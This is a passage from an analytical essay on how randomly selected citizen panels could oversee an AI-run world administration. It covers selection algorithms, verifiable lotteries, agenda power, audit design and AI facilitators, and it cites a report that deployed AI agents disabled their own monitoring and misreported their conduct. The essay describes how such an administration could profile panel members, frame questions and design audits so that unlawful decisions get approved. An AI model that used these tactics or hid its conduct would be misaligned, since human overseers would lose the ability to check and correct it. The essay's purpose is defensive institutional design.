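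Organisers could set a quota for trust in the administration, since some assemblies already use quotas for opinions. They would first need to know how many people distrust it, but surveys miss some of the same people who ignore invitations. They would also have to rely on volunteers to report their own views. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia point out that volunteers may lie to improve their chances of selection, because nobody can verify a stated belief. Under an automated administration, critics would have a further reason to lie, because their answers might end up in a government file.

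Compulsory service, as in León's scheme, would remove most self-selection, but somebody would have to excuse the sick, parents of small children and people who cannot travel. If the administration controlled these exemptions, it could excuse its critics much more readily than its supporters.

### Choosing among the volunteers

A selection algorithm then picks a panel from the volunteers that meets the quotas. The earlier algorithms that Flanigan and colleagues examined filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled how likely each volunteer was to be chosen. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent, but one of these algorithms gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 percent. The people it was least likely to pick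 tended to have several traits that were common among the volunteers.

The replacement, called Leximin, first builds a collection of panels that all meet the quotas and assigns each panel a probability. It chooses the panels and probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel according to those probabilities. For the 1,727 volunteers, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6 percent. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used Leximin more than 40 times.

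Leximin introduced a new weakness because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, as Baharav and Flanigan explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). Someone who guesses which traits are scarce among the volunteers can claim to have them and be certain of a seat. An administration that wanted allies on the panel could send volunteers who falsely claimed those traits, and it would know better than anyone which traits were scarce.

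Baharav and Flanigan's alternative, Goldilocks, penalises both very high and very low chances of selection. Its basic version minimises the highest chance divided by the average plus the average divided by the lowest. With an average chance of 10 percent, a lottery whose chances run from 5 to 20 percent scores 2 + 2 = 4. The score rises to 12 if either the highest chance increases to 100 percent or the lowest falls to 1 percent. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to the best achievable result for both the highest and the lowest chance.

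De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, aim instead to make every valid panel equally likely. Their method gives each panel the same chance as drawing names blindly and starting again until the quotas are met, but it is much faster. It drew a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. In the cases they compared, the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 3.4 percent, against 8 percent under Leximin.

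That drawback may be worth accepting for an overseeing panel. Once someone has set the quotas, the method leaves organisers no discretion over anyone's odds of selection and makes the panel as hard to predict as the quotas allow. But an administration that set the quotas could still influence the panel's makeup by requiring exact balance by age and region while leaving out any trait that divided its supporters from its critics.

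Some of the people chosen will not turn up. The Irish Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* lists 53 replacements in an assembly with 99 citizen members, and 20 of those replaced had never attended a meeting. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out more often than others in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Their algorithm uses past records to estimate each member's chance of leaving, then picks the reserves most likely to restore the panel's balance.

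That calculation assumes that members drop out independently, for reasons such as illness or childcare. Intimidation would break this assumption, since one threat could drive out many members of the same group. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, allow for linked departures. They choose a panel that holds up as well as possible against the worst pattern of dropouts within a set distance of the estimates, while keeping each volunteer's chance of selection between two limits. They had bad weather and communication failures in mind, but the same mathematics applies to a hostile government. However, preparing for too strong an adversary tended to do more harm than preparing for one that was too weak.

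### Who runs the draw

Ireland also shows that a few improperly recruited members can spoil a panel's vote. In January 2018 its assembly voted on how the country should hold referendums. According to *Statement from the Citizens Assembly*, seven of the members present were replacements whom a single RED C recruiter had found through friends and family and contacted by phone. The assembly's secretariat discovered this through a random check. The chair, Mary Laffoy, concluded that the majority view could no longer be determined on four of the questions; on two of them the leading answer had received 52 and 51 percent. The check worked because the secretariat was reviewing another organisation's recruitment, and it would offer little protection if the world administration did both jobs.

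The administration could also get a friendly panel without planting anyone. If it could run the lottery in private, it could discard the results it disliked and announce the first one that suited it. For the faction with a 2 percent chance of winning 101 seats, the chance of a majority within 100 tries would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Every draw would be random, and the published panel could pass any statistical test of its age, sex and region. With a panel of 501, an even chance of success would take about 230,000 tries, which a computer could do easily.

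The remedy is to allow only one draw and let the public watch it. For a panel in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers turn Leximin's output into a list of 1,000 equally likely panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits of the winning number in a live broadcast. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the 1,000 panels included them, and so work out their chance. Organisers have to publish the numbered list before anyone knows the digits, or they could move a favoured panel to the winning number.

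A short list makes the draw easy to follow, but anyone with the names behind the 1,000 panels could study them all before the machines start. Organisers can shorten the time between releasing the names and the draw, or keep the names secret and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry.

If people in different countries distrust one another's lottery machines, they can produce the random number together. In a method called commit-and-reveal, each participant picks a secret number and publishes its fingerprint. Once all the fingerprints are in, everyone reveals their numbers, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. A public formula then combines the numbers into the one that picks the panel. Nobody can change their number after seeing the others, so one honest participant is enough to make the result unpredictable,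 provided that everyone reveals.

The last participant to reveal can cheat, however, by calculating the result first and refusing to reveal if they dislike it. Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, call this the method's principal vulnerability, and they built a prototype to counter it. The problem grows quickly when participants collude. If the rules simply leave out missing numbers, seven colluding participants who reveal last can choose among 128 results, because each can either reveal or stay silent. That would raise their chance of getting a result they want from 2 percent to about 92 percent.

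*Practical and Verifiable Electronic Sortition* (2020) closes this gap with a deliberately slow calculation. Everyone who registers for the lottery contributes a string of characters and receives a signed receipt. A server combines the strings and feeds them into a function that takes longer to compute than registration lasts, so nobody can know the result while they can still influence it. The server publishes the result with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. A registrant whose string was left out can use the receipt to show that the draw was invalid.

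None of this protects against a doctored register. If critics made up 60 percent of the population and the administration deleted half of them from the register, their share of the list would fall to 43 percent, and even a flawless draw would reproduce that error. If 2 percent of the remaining critics then accepted their invitations, compared with 5 percent of everyone else, critics would get only 23 percent of the seats. People can check whether their own names are on the list, but this does not reveal invented entries. To find those, auditors would have to visit a random sample of the entries, and to find missing people they would have to pick residents at random and look them up. Both checks need auditors whom the administration does not appoint. Even then, the administration could withhold invitations or reject inconvenient volunteers as ineligible.

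### Pressure on the people drawn

The lottery protects best against bribery before the draw, because no one can bribe a meaningful share of humanity in advance. Once 1,000 volunteers are competing for 100 seats, a briber who knew their names would have to pay about ten of them for each seat gained. After the draw, the briber would have to pay only one. On a panel of 101 that leaned 61 to 40 against the administration, changing eleven votes would reverse the verdict. Athens left no time for bribery after the draw, but modern organisers often pick members months before the first meeting, as Assos and colleagues note, which leaves plenty of time to find out who they are and what they want.

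The administration could influence panel members with much more than money. It might control a member's job, housing permit or medical treatment, and it could threaten to withdraw them without putting anything in writing. It could also use its records to profile each member, predict who was wavering and work out which argument or favour would move them. Threats could succeed even without changing any votes if enough frightened members resigned.

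Short terms reduce the time available for all this. In *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia compares an assembly to a legislature whose members have agreed never to seek another term. The comparison is less comforting for a panel overseeing a world administration. A retiring politician can find work outside the government, but the administration would still run panel members' lives after they went home, and could reward or punish them long after their terms had ended.

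Anonymity would help if it lasted. The Irish organisers asked the media not to photograph members before their first meeting, according to Equality by Lot's *The allotted Irish Citizens' Assembly sends its recommendations to the Oireachtas* (2017), but the assembly then broadcast its plenary sessions live. The assembly had good reason to be open. Ballange (2024) argues that the public should trust a panel's recommendations only if its deliberations have been open throughout and its members can justify the outcome to their fellow citizens. A panel could meet much of this demand by publishing its evidence, arguments and vote totals while withholding members' names, faces and voices. Critics still could not question individual members, and some would suspect that the panel did not exist.

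Hiding panel members from the public is much easier than hiding them from the administration. Somebody has to pay them, book their travel and explain their absence to their employers, and an administration that handled payrolls and transport could work out who they were from those records alone.

Secret ballots protect members even after their names leak. A member who takes a bribe cannot prove how they voted, so the briber may be paying for nothing. The protection fails if the vote is unanimous, or if a member's remarks in discussion reveal their vote. It also fails against a collective threat, such as a warning that every member will suffer if the panel restores the basin's water. The administration would need only the members' names to carry out such a threat, so the people who recruit, pay and transport members would have to keep their records on systems that the administration cannot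 read.

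## Who writes the question: mandates, agendas and staff

Even a fairly drawn panel that nobody has bribed or threatened can answer only the question it is given, and the sponsor of an assembly usually writes that question and supplies the staff. For Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, the government chose the topic, the prime minister nominated the chair, and seconded civil servants formed the secretariat (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026, *Reflections from the Chair*). Ni Shuilleabhain, who chaired the assembly, thinks this arrangement kept government departments from influencing it, because parliament stepped back once it had set the terms.

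Critics of sortition fear that the people who frame the question, plan the sessions and draft the texts will rule through the panel. In an automated administration, the AI systems under review might do that work.

The wording of the question could decide the farming basin's complaint. An honest panel might find that the drought made some cut necessary, that a 20 percent cut was better than none, and that this particular cut broke the law. If the administration asked only about the first two points, it could announce that the people had approved its decision.

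### Why lawmaking by lot favours the staff

Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries as an alternative to legislatures chosen by lot. He is concerned about how long it takes to become competent at a job without fixed limits, not about ordinary people's intelligence. Legislators argue about which problems deserve attention. Their decisions also draw on the same money and affect one another, so a member can't judge a water law without some view on farming, industry and taxes. Bagg thinks even the most gifted members would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers. Whoever provided the training could steer them, and powerful interests would try hard to capture the trainers.

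Longer terms would give members time to learn, but fewer kinds of people could serve, and those who did would gradually turn into politicians. They would form factions, think about their careers and absorb the assumptions of the officials and experts around them.

Shorter terms leave less time for corruption but make members more dependent on the staff. Bagg points to professional regulators, who often favour the industry they regulate because they rely on it for information. Panel members with a few weeks' experience would hardly do better.

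A third option is to give each body a single subject, so that its members can master it quickly. But somebody has to decide where water policy ends and industrial policy begins, and how much each body may spend. Bagg expects facilitators to settle these questions behind the scenes, although they may be the most important ones. In elected systems, political parties settle them. He admits that parties are open to capture too, but they compete in public, and voters who dislike the result have a clear way to change it.

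He is therefore less critical of plans that put a chamber chosen by lot beside an elected one. Members chosen by lot would still have to judge the wisdom of whole laws, and would probably take their cues from the parties, but the parties would contest the agenda openly. A world administration without an elected chamber would lack even this open contest.

Supporters of fully allotted legislatures, including Landemore and the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, argue that elected politicians come from a narrow class, depend on wealthy backers and have careers to protect. Guerrero worries that an elected chamber would spoil an allotted one. Landemore has argued that a diverse group of ordinary people can solve problems better than an elected assembly.

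In response to the worry about staff, supporters of allotted legislatures argue that elected members also rely on officials, experts and lobbyists, yet the public still holds them responsible for the laws they pass. A member can defer to an expert on a technical point and still be ready to challenge the expert's advice. An allotted legislature could also control its own agenda, as parliaments do, instead of working under a committee of organisers.

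The disagreement is about whether newcomers could take control of the agenda before the staff had settled it for them. Bagg denies that the potential benefits of an allotted legislature justify the risk. He thinks its members would depend on staff for as long as the legislature lasted, and that this dependence would erode the benefits every year. If the danger came only from the transition, a society could accept it once and enjoy the benefits afterwards.

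### A jury for a single charge

Bagg's juries would work much like trial juries. They would hear a case when an outside group with a recognised interest appealed against a decision. The law would also require a jury for every decision above a certain size, such as those on large mergers or defence contracts. Service would be compulsory and last a few days or weeks.

The jurors would decide whether the officials favoured a private actor or faction at the expense of a defined public interest, a yes-or-no question whose terms the law fixes in advance. The decision's opponents would carry the burden of proof, which could be heavier for some decisions than others. The law might require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the firm winning a defence contract had manipulated officials, but for a merger it might require only proof of harm to the public interest, regardless of intent.

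Jurors would get most of their information from advocates for each side, whose bias would be obvious, instead of from staff who claimed to be neutral. They would also take the law as given. Bagg argues that people can often recognise a violation of the public interest even when they disagree about what that interest requires. For example, experts may dispute which auction of broadcasting rights would raise the most money, but nobody thinks it should involve bribing the auctioneer.

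This remedy works well for a government with rivals, journalists and disgruntled employees. Bagg expects accusations to come from third parties or from anonymous sources inside the government. If AI systems did most of the work, there would be few insiders to leak anything. Residents who can see a dry canal may still never notice many small decisions that together favour the industrial zone.

The administration could also keep cases away from juries by deciding who has a recognised interest. Where review is automatic, it could avoid a jury by splitting a large cut into smaller ones. For example, if the law sent every cut above 10 percent to a jury, the administration could impose four cuts of 5 percentage points each.

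Choosing decisions for review by lottery would be harder to evade. If the administration made 10,000 water decisions a year and 1 percent were unlawful, a random audit of 200 would have an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of catching at least one unlawful decision, and the administration could not tell beforehand which decisions would be audited. It would have to publish a complete list of its decisions before the draw, and someone independent would have to check that nothing was missing.

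Somebody has to pay the residents' advocate, who will probably also need an AI system to analyse the case. If the administration licensed the advocate or ran that system, it could end up supplying both sides of the argument. Repaying successful challengers, which Bagg mentions as an existing tool against capture, helps only those who can afford to bring a challenge. A better arrangement would give the advocates a fixed share of public revenue that the administration could not cut, and let them choose their own AI tools.

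The charge also needs rewriting. An AI system could systematically shortchange the basin without anyone having bribed or pressured it, and a test based on intention would clear it. The looser standard that Bagg suggests for mergers fits better because it is based on harm. The administration would also control most of the evidence, so placing a heavy burden of proof on the residents could guarantee that they lose.

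### Four tasks for an assembly

The Effective Altruism Forum post on AI assemblies, mentioned earlier, proposes that assemblies set values, limit emergency action in advance and review officials' conduct afterwards, while specialists diagnose technical failures.

In the basin, an assembly might decide how much of their harvest farmers should lose before towns must ration water. It might also forbid emergency cuts above 15 percent that last more than 30 days. Engineers would work out why a forecast had missed the drought, and a later panel would judge whether the administration had kept to the rules.

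This division keeps lay people away from work that needs speed and special training, but Bagg's objection still applies to setting values, which is as open-ended as lawmaking. The tasks also depend on one another. A later panel can hardly judge whether a mistaken forecast excuses the cut if it has to accept the specialists' account of the mistake. Whoever can declare an emergency also decides which set of rules applies. An administration could call an ordinary shortage an emergency to escape the normal limits, unless the declaration lapsed after a few days or needed a panel's consent.

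### What a take-it-or-leave-it offer can win

The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal worked out in the 1970s how much power comes from making the only proposal. In their agenda-setter model, one party makes a proposal, voters accept or reject it, and a known fallback takes effect if they reject it.

Suppose panel members disagree about the best size for the water cut, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The median member, with half the others on either side, wants a cut of 10 percent, and the administration wants 30 percent. If rejection means no cut, the median member will accept anything up to 20 percent, because 20 is as far from 10 as 0 is. Everyone who wants a larger cut than the median member will also prefer 20 percent to nothing, so a proposal of 20 percent passes. The administration gets twice the cut the median member wanted without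 lying to anyone.

If rejection means a 5 percent cut instead, only offers up to 15 pass. In general, for a median ideal *m* and a fallback *q*, the administration can get a cut of

*m* + |*m* − *q*|,

up to the 30 percent that it wants. Its power depends on how far the fallback lies from what the median member wants.

| If the panel rejects the offer | Cut the administration can get |
|---|---|
| Farms receive 10 percent more water | 30 percent |
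| No cut | 20 percent |
| A 5 percent cut | 15 percent |
| A 10 percent cut | 10 percent |
| A 20 percent cut stays in force | 20 percent |
| A 30 percent cut stays in force | 30 percent |

In the last two cases, the administration has acted first and offers nothing better. The rule about what happens after a rejection can therefore matter as much as the vote. If the administration can choose what happens then, it can get everything it wants by making rejection dangerous, for instance by threatening to release water that the reservoirs can't spare.

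The administration also benefits from knowing what the members want. Suppose the median member's ideal cut is either 8 or 12 percent, with equal probability, and rejection means no cut. An offer of 16 percent would pass in both cases, while 24 percent would pass only half the time, for an average cut of 12 percent. An administration that has to guess would do better to offer 16 percent. If it had profiled the members accurately, it could offer 16 or 24 percent as appropriate and get an average of 20 percent. Keeping members' views private would therefore lower the basin's average cut by 4 percentage points.

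The options put to Bagg's juries can also sway them. Jurors are supposed to judge only whether a decision broke the rules, but some would hesitate to cancel an unlawful 20 percent water cut if that meant having no cut in the middle of a drought. The jury needs a third choice, such as cancelling the cut while a modest temporary limit applies. Merely sending the decision back would let the administration choose what to propose next.

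### The French convention on climate

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate provides unusually detailed evidence on whether organisers can control a panel with real influence. It followed the Yellow Vests protests, which began in 2018 partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to put them into effect by regulation. About 150 people chosen by lot met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on observations by 30 researchers who followed the process.

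The prime minister set the remit in a letter, asking for measures to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He also named two co-chairs of a governance committee, who appointed its other 13 members. Two members of the convention joined the committee in rotation.

This committee planned the sessions, chose most of the experts and divided the work into five themes: housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and labour. All five dealt with demand for energy, so the convention hardly discussed how France should generate its electricity, including how much nuclear power it should use.

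Members did change the agenda when they objected strongly enough. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax. During an expert discussion in the second, a few members interrupted angrily, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The convention never took up the issue again, and at the end 57 percent of those voting favoured a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase. Both the organisers and the majority that initially supported the tax had lost control of the question, so a handful of forceful members can also set a panel's agenda.

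Experts and lawyers played an unusually large part. Macron had asked for proposals that the state could apply directly, so a technical group of 19 and a legal group of six helped turn ideas into detailed measures. Giraudet and colleagues saw some experts push their own measures or dismiss others, and facilitators did not always step in. Members sometimes got no answer when they asked for particular speakers. Even so, members surveyed at the end thought the staff and experts had done more to refine proposals than to invent them.

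The members also got some control over the legal drafting. Representatives of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the advisory chamber that hosted the convention, did not want members to vote on the lawyers' texts. Under a compromise, members could reject any text that at least 15 of them thought had changed their meaning, and they rejected five of the 95. But the final report also recommended a larger role for the Council, whose future was then in doubt, although this had no direct connection with cutting emissions.

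The voting rules gave the organisers more influence than the drafting did. Members learned the rules only a few hours before the final votes. They had to vote on 150 measures in 44 blocks of up to 13 each, and many complained that they could not reject one measure without rejecting the whole block. All but one block passed, most with at least 85 percent support.

Voting on measures as a block can hide opposition. Suppose everyone values measure A at 3 points, while 60 percent of members dislike measure B, valuing it at −1. B would lose on its own, but a block of A and B would pass unanimously because even B's opponents would gain 2 points overall.

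Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers strongly framed the debate but that the members remained responsible for the result. Members refused, for example, to request referendums on their technical proposals, although prominent organisers had encouraged them to. But the researchers could not watch the governance committee's own meetings, so they may have missed influence where it mattered most. One of the researchers, Landemore, is also a leading advocate of legislatures chosen by lot.

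Counts of the convention's success vary because they measure different things. A week after the last session, Macron backed 146 of the 149 approved proposals, or 98 percent. By February 2021 the government had put only about 10 percent into effect directly. Others entered the July 2021 climate law in altered form, and critics said the law dropped or weakened many proposals, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal website. The government also abandoned the promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution.

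The share of proposals counted as adopted depends on whether weakened ones are included. If a government adopted 10 of 100 proposals unchanged, weakened 40 and dropped the rest, its critics could report 10 percent and its ministers 50. Neither figure would measure the effect on emissions. The French government's study estimated that the measures in its draft law would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, and the High Council on Climate, an advisory body, suggested that the true effect was smaller. When the panel's members met again to judge the follow-up, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10. However, about 20 of them voted zero on this question and in many of the votes on individual measures, probably as a protest.

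Members could stand up to the organisers partly because the schedule was loose and the government needed the convention to succeed. A televised walkout would have embarrassed Macron. A walkout might not matter to a world administration, and an AI secretariat could prepare for objections long before anyone raised them.

### Giving citizens control of the agenda

In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a randomly selected body chooses the questions. The region has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which voted unanimously in 2019 to create a permanent citizens' dialogue (Niessen and Reuchamps 2020, *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*). A Citizens' Council of 24 people sets topics and convenes temporary panels, which write the recommendations. Council members are drawn by lot from former panel members, so they know how the process works.

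The Council also follows up on a panel's recommendations after the panel ends. Parliament can reject them but has to explain why. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), a panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group's call for a total ban led to one in 2025.

The Council shares control with a permanent secretary, employed by the parliament, who gives the panels information, invites experts and selects an outside moderator. The parliament has also gained a share of the agenda, because at least one topic must now come from the body in which the political parties set the parliamentary agenda, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model*. Politicians wanted advice on issues they were about to decide. This rule could make the panels more useful, but it could also keep them busy with the politicians' questions, and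 Velghe and colleagues recommend watching how far parliament's influence grows.

In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues classified the political response to the first two panels, on care and on inclusive education.

| Response to recommendations | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
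| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Already existed, according to politicians | 4 | 5 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 |

Politicians fully supported only 8 of the 44 recommendations, or 18 percent. The share rises to 59 percent if the recommendations they modified are included, and to 80 percent if those that supposedly existed already are added. Some changes reversed the direction of a proposal. The care panel wanted several kinds of nursing course, with easy transfers between them. Politicians feared that this would lower standards, and instead made it easier for people with lower qualifications in care to enter further training.

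Choosing the question therefore did not give citizens control over the answer. But through the Council, they can notice such changes and object. Velghe and colleagues think the Council's powers over the agenda and the follow-up are the main reason citizens feel the process belongs to them. Niessen and Reuchamps, who contributed to both evaluations, also helped design the model.

For *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, Junius (2025) interviewed people about the risk of capture in Ostbelgien. The complicated procedures leave considerable room for capture, and few outsiders would notice it because the media barely cover the panels. Dividing power among several bodies reduces the risk significantly. Junius studied how vulnerable the system seemed, not how often anyone had captured it, so the study is little evidence of how the system would withstand a determined attack.

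A council chosen by lot can also lose its role. In the German city of Aachen, a committee of former panel members used to discuss proposed topics and recommend one to a committee of the city council. Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen* reports that a procedural change in February 2026 gave the selection to the citizens' secretariat. A world constitution would have to protect the powers of the council chosen by lot from the administration and let that council hire and dismiss its own staff. Otherwise the council could choose the topic while an AI secretariat decided everything that followed.

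### Amendments, rival proposals and petitions

A right to amend would remove most of the advantage in the water example. If any member could propose a 10 percent cut, a majority would prefer it to a 20 percent cut, and no other figure could win a majority against it.

Competing proposals have a similar effect. If the administration proposes 20 and the residents propose 5, the residents win because 5 is closer to the median of 10. The administration would do better to propose 14, the residents could answer with 7, and both would move towards the median. This protection is lost if the administration writes all the options, because it could propose 20, 25 and 30 and describe the result as the public's choice.

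*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper posted on the blog Equality by Lot, proposes that any legislator could put forward a bill or an agenda item, and that juries of 500 to 1,000 people would choose among the competing proposals. One reader objected that the legislators could still keep popular ideas off the list. The author replied that an idea would need only one legislator's support. Juries would also appoint the moderators and could remove them. Under an automated administration, cities, regional governments or residents' groups would have to take the legislators' place.

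Even a free right to amend leaves some power to whoever orders the votes, once there are more than two ways to share the water. Suppose that three equal groups on the panel rank three plans like this:

- Group 1: farms first, then towns, then factories.
- Group 2: towns first, then factories, then farms.
- Group 3: factories first, then farms, then towns.

Two groups out of three prefer the farm plan to the town plan, two prefer the town plan to the factory plan, and two prefer the factory plan to the farm plan. An administration that favours factories could hold the vote between farms and towns first, then put the winning farm plan against the factory plan, which would win. Drawing the order of the votes by lot would leave the result to chance but prevent anyone from arranging it.

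Petitions would let people outside the panel raise questions, but the signature threshold is hard to set. Ostbelgien originally required 100 signatures for a topic from the public, about 0.13 percent of its inhabitants, and dropped the rule because topics rarely reached it. The same share of the world's population would be more than 10 million people, ten times the population of the farming basin. If the threshold applied only to the people affected by a decision, a petition from the basin would need about 1,300 signatures.

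Someone also has to read the petitions. The public sent the French convention about 3,400 contributions, but its members already had too much to read and made little use of them. A global panel would receive far more. It could draw some petitions by lot and read them in full, or have AI systems summarise them all.

### AI facilitators and drafters

In the best-known experiment with AI mediation, published in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and each participant wrote down an opinion. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule selected one based on those rankings. The participants criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Participants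 preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

The system looked for wording that the participants would endorse. An administration could use the same kind of prediction to find the largest water cut that a panel would tolerate. In the earlier example, this knowledge raised the administration's average gain from 16 to 20 percent. A mediator that can predict what people will accept is helpful only if it has no preferred outcome.

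Governments have since used AI to handle far more material. Weinberg (2026) gives two examples in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*. Fort Collins, Colorado, analysed more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, and Engaged California, a state programme, first asked residents about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. These projects show that AI can process more comments than a small staff could handle, but they don't establish whether the summaries were fair.

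Weinberg warns that current summarising tools tend to understate disagreement, omit unusual views and favour the way speakers of the majority language frame an issue. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 describe its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could put those 200 under a general heading such as "community impact" without anyone noticing. No international standard exists for these tools, and public bodies often lack the staff to check what their suppliers deliver.

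Members could check a summary by reading a random sample of the original comments. If 2 percent of the comments raise an issue, a sample of 200 will include at least one of them about 98 percent of the time. Someone independent would have to draw the sample, since the administration could leave out the same comments that the summary omitted. Weinberg would also show people how the system had classified their comments and let them object, and he would bar any tool that protects minority views less well than human summarisers do.

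Using several AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five systems has a 30 percent chance of missing the basin's complaint. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. If they all make the same mistakes, they will all miss it 30 percent of the time. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that found leading models' values were often more extreme than the public's, which suggests that shared mistakes are a real danger.

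AI facilitators could spread a bias just as widely. Junius cites experiments in which human facilitators influenced discussions in very subtle ways. If ten people each facilitated one table, one who favoured the administration would affect only that table. A single AI system could run all ten, and if it called on some speakers sooner or described some objections as minor, it would affect the whole panel. Members could compare the tables' discussions and find nothing unusual, because the system would have treated every table the same way.

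The panel could limit this risk by having some tables deliberate without AI and comparing their conclusions with the others. It could also write its own verdict, even if the wording is clumsy, and use AI only to translate it. Members who disagreed could attach their reasons in their own words, and no system would be allowed to replace these with a summary.

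## What the panel is told: dependence on the administration for information

A panel that writes its own question and hires its own staff still needs facts, and in a case like the farming basin's, the administration would hold most of them. The administration might lie, but often it would not need to. If it decides which checks to run, and the panel learns about its conduct only through those checks, the panel may approve decisions it should reject, even when every statement in the file is true.

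### How an honest audit can mislead

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) calculates how much someone can gain by designing an investigation, without falsifying its results. In its example, a prosecutor must report the full outcome to the judge but may choose whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The prosecutor can double the conviction rate even though the judge reasons perfectly and knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction.

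The same numbers can be applied to the basin. Suppose the panel initially thinks a cut of this kind is 30 percent likely to be lawful, and upholds any cut it considers at least 50 percent likely to be lawful. It would cancel every cut if it had no further information, and uphold 30 in every 100 if it had complete information. The administration can get more cuts upheld by commissioning an audit that clears every lawful cut and three in seven of the unlawful ones. Out of 100 cuts, the audit clears all 30 lawful ones and 30 of the 70 unlawful ones. A cleared cut is therefore exactly 50 percent likely to be lawful, so the panel upholds all 60.

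An audit like this need not look suspicious. It might compare the size of each cut with the fall in the river but never check who received the water. It would then pass every lawful cut, along with unlawful cuts that were the right size for the drought but favoured the industrial zone. It would fail only the cuts that were too large. If the cuts it wrongly passed made up three-sevenths of the unlawful ones, the audit would produce these results.

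The audit does not make the panel right more often. Without it, the panel cancels every cut and is right 70 times in 100. When the panel follows the audit, it correctly upholds 30 cuts and correctly cancels 40, which is also 70 in 100. The audit would still seem reliable to anyone who rechecked only its findings against the administration, because all 40 cuts it rejects are unlawful and its mistakes are all among the cuts it cleared.

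A stricter panel is harder to manipulate. If the panel believes that a share *p* of cuts are lawful, and upholds a cut only when it is at least *t* confident that the cut is lawful, the administration can win approval for at most *p*/*t* of its cuts, as long as *p* is below *t*.

| Confidence the panel requires | Cuts upheld per 100 | Unlawful cuts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 60 | 30 |
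| 75 percent | 40 | 10 |
| 90 percent | 33 | 3 |

But a strict standard is risky when even the best audit makes honest mistakes. Suppose the audit wrongly clears one unlawful cut in ten. It would clear 30 lawful cuts and 7 unlawful ones, so a cleared cut would be 81 percent likely to be lawful. A panel that required 90 percent certainty would cancel all 37, including the 30 that a drought had made necessary.

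A trusting panel would learn even less. If it initially thought cuts were 60 percent likely to be lawful, it would uphold them all by default, and the administration would do best to commission no audit. This is a realistic danger because trusting people are more likely to volunteer. One remedy is a rule that a disputed cut lapses unless the administration proves its case.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found strong experimental support for the basic model. Participants who designed the tests made them unreliable in the way the theory predicts, and the people who received the results followed them.

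Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor reports the result honestly. Deployed AI agents have already misreported their own conduct, as OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the model to a body, such as a central bank, that usually publishes its official findings but sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants.

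Suppose the basin's auditor is perfect, but the administration secretly dictates the auditor's report three times in seven. The auditor would again clear all 30 lawful cuts and, on average, 30 of the 70 unlawful ones, so the panel would uphold 60. If the panel thought the chance of interference was any higher than three in seven, it would stop believing clearances and cancel every cut. An administration that mostly obeyed the law would therefore have its own reasons to want an auditor it could not influence.

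### Why more members cannot make up for poor evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that enlarging a group can make its majority votes more reliable. His theorem applies to yes-or-no questions when all members are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member of a 501-person panel were right 60 percent of the time, the majority would then be wrong only about 3 times in a million.

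The case for trusting a majority vote depends mostly on members making their errors independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they have read the same reports or heard the same witnesses. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but the same false river measurement can still mislead all of them.

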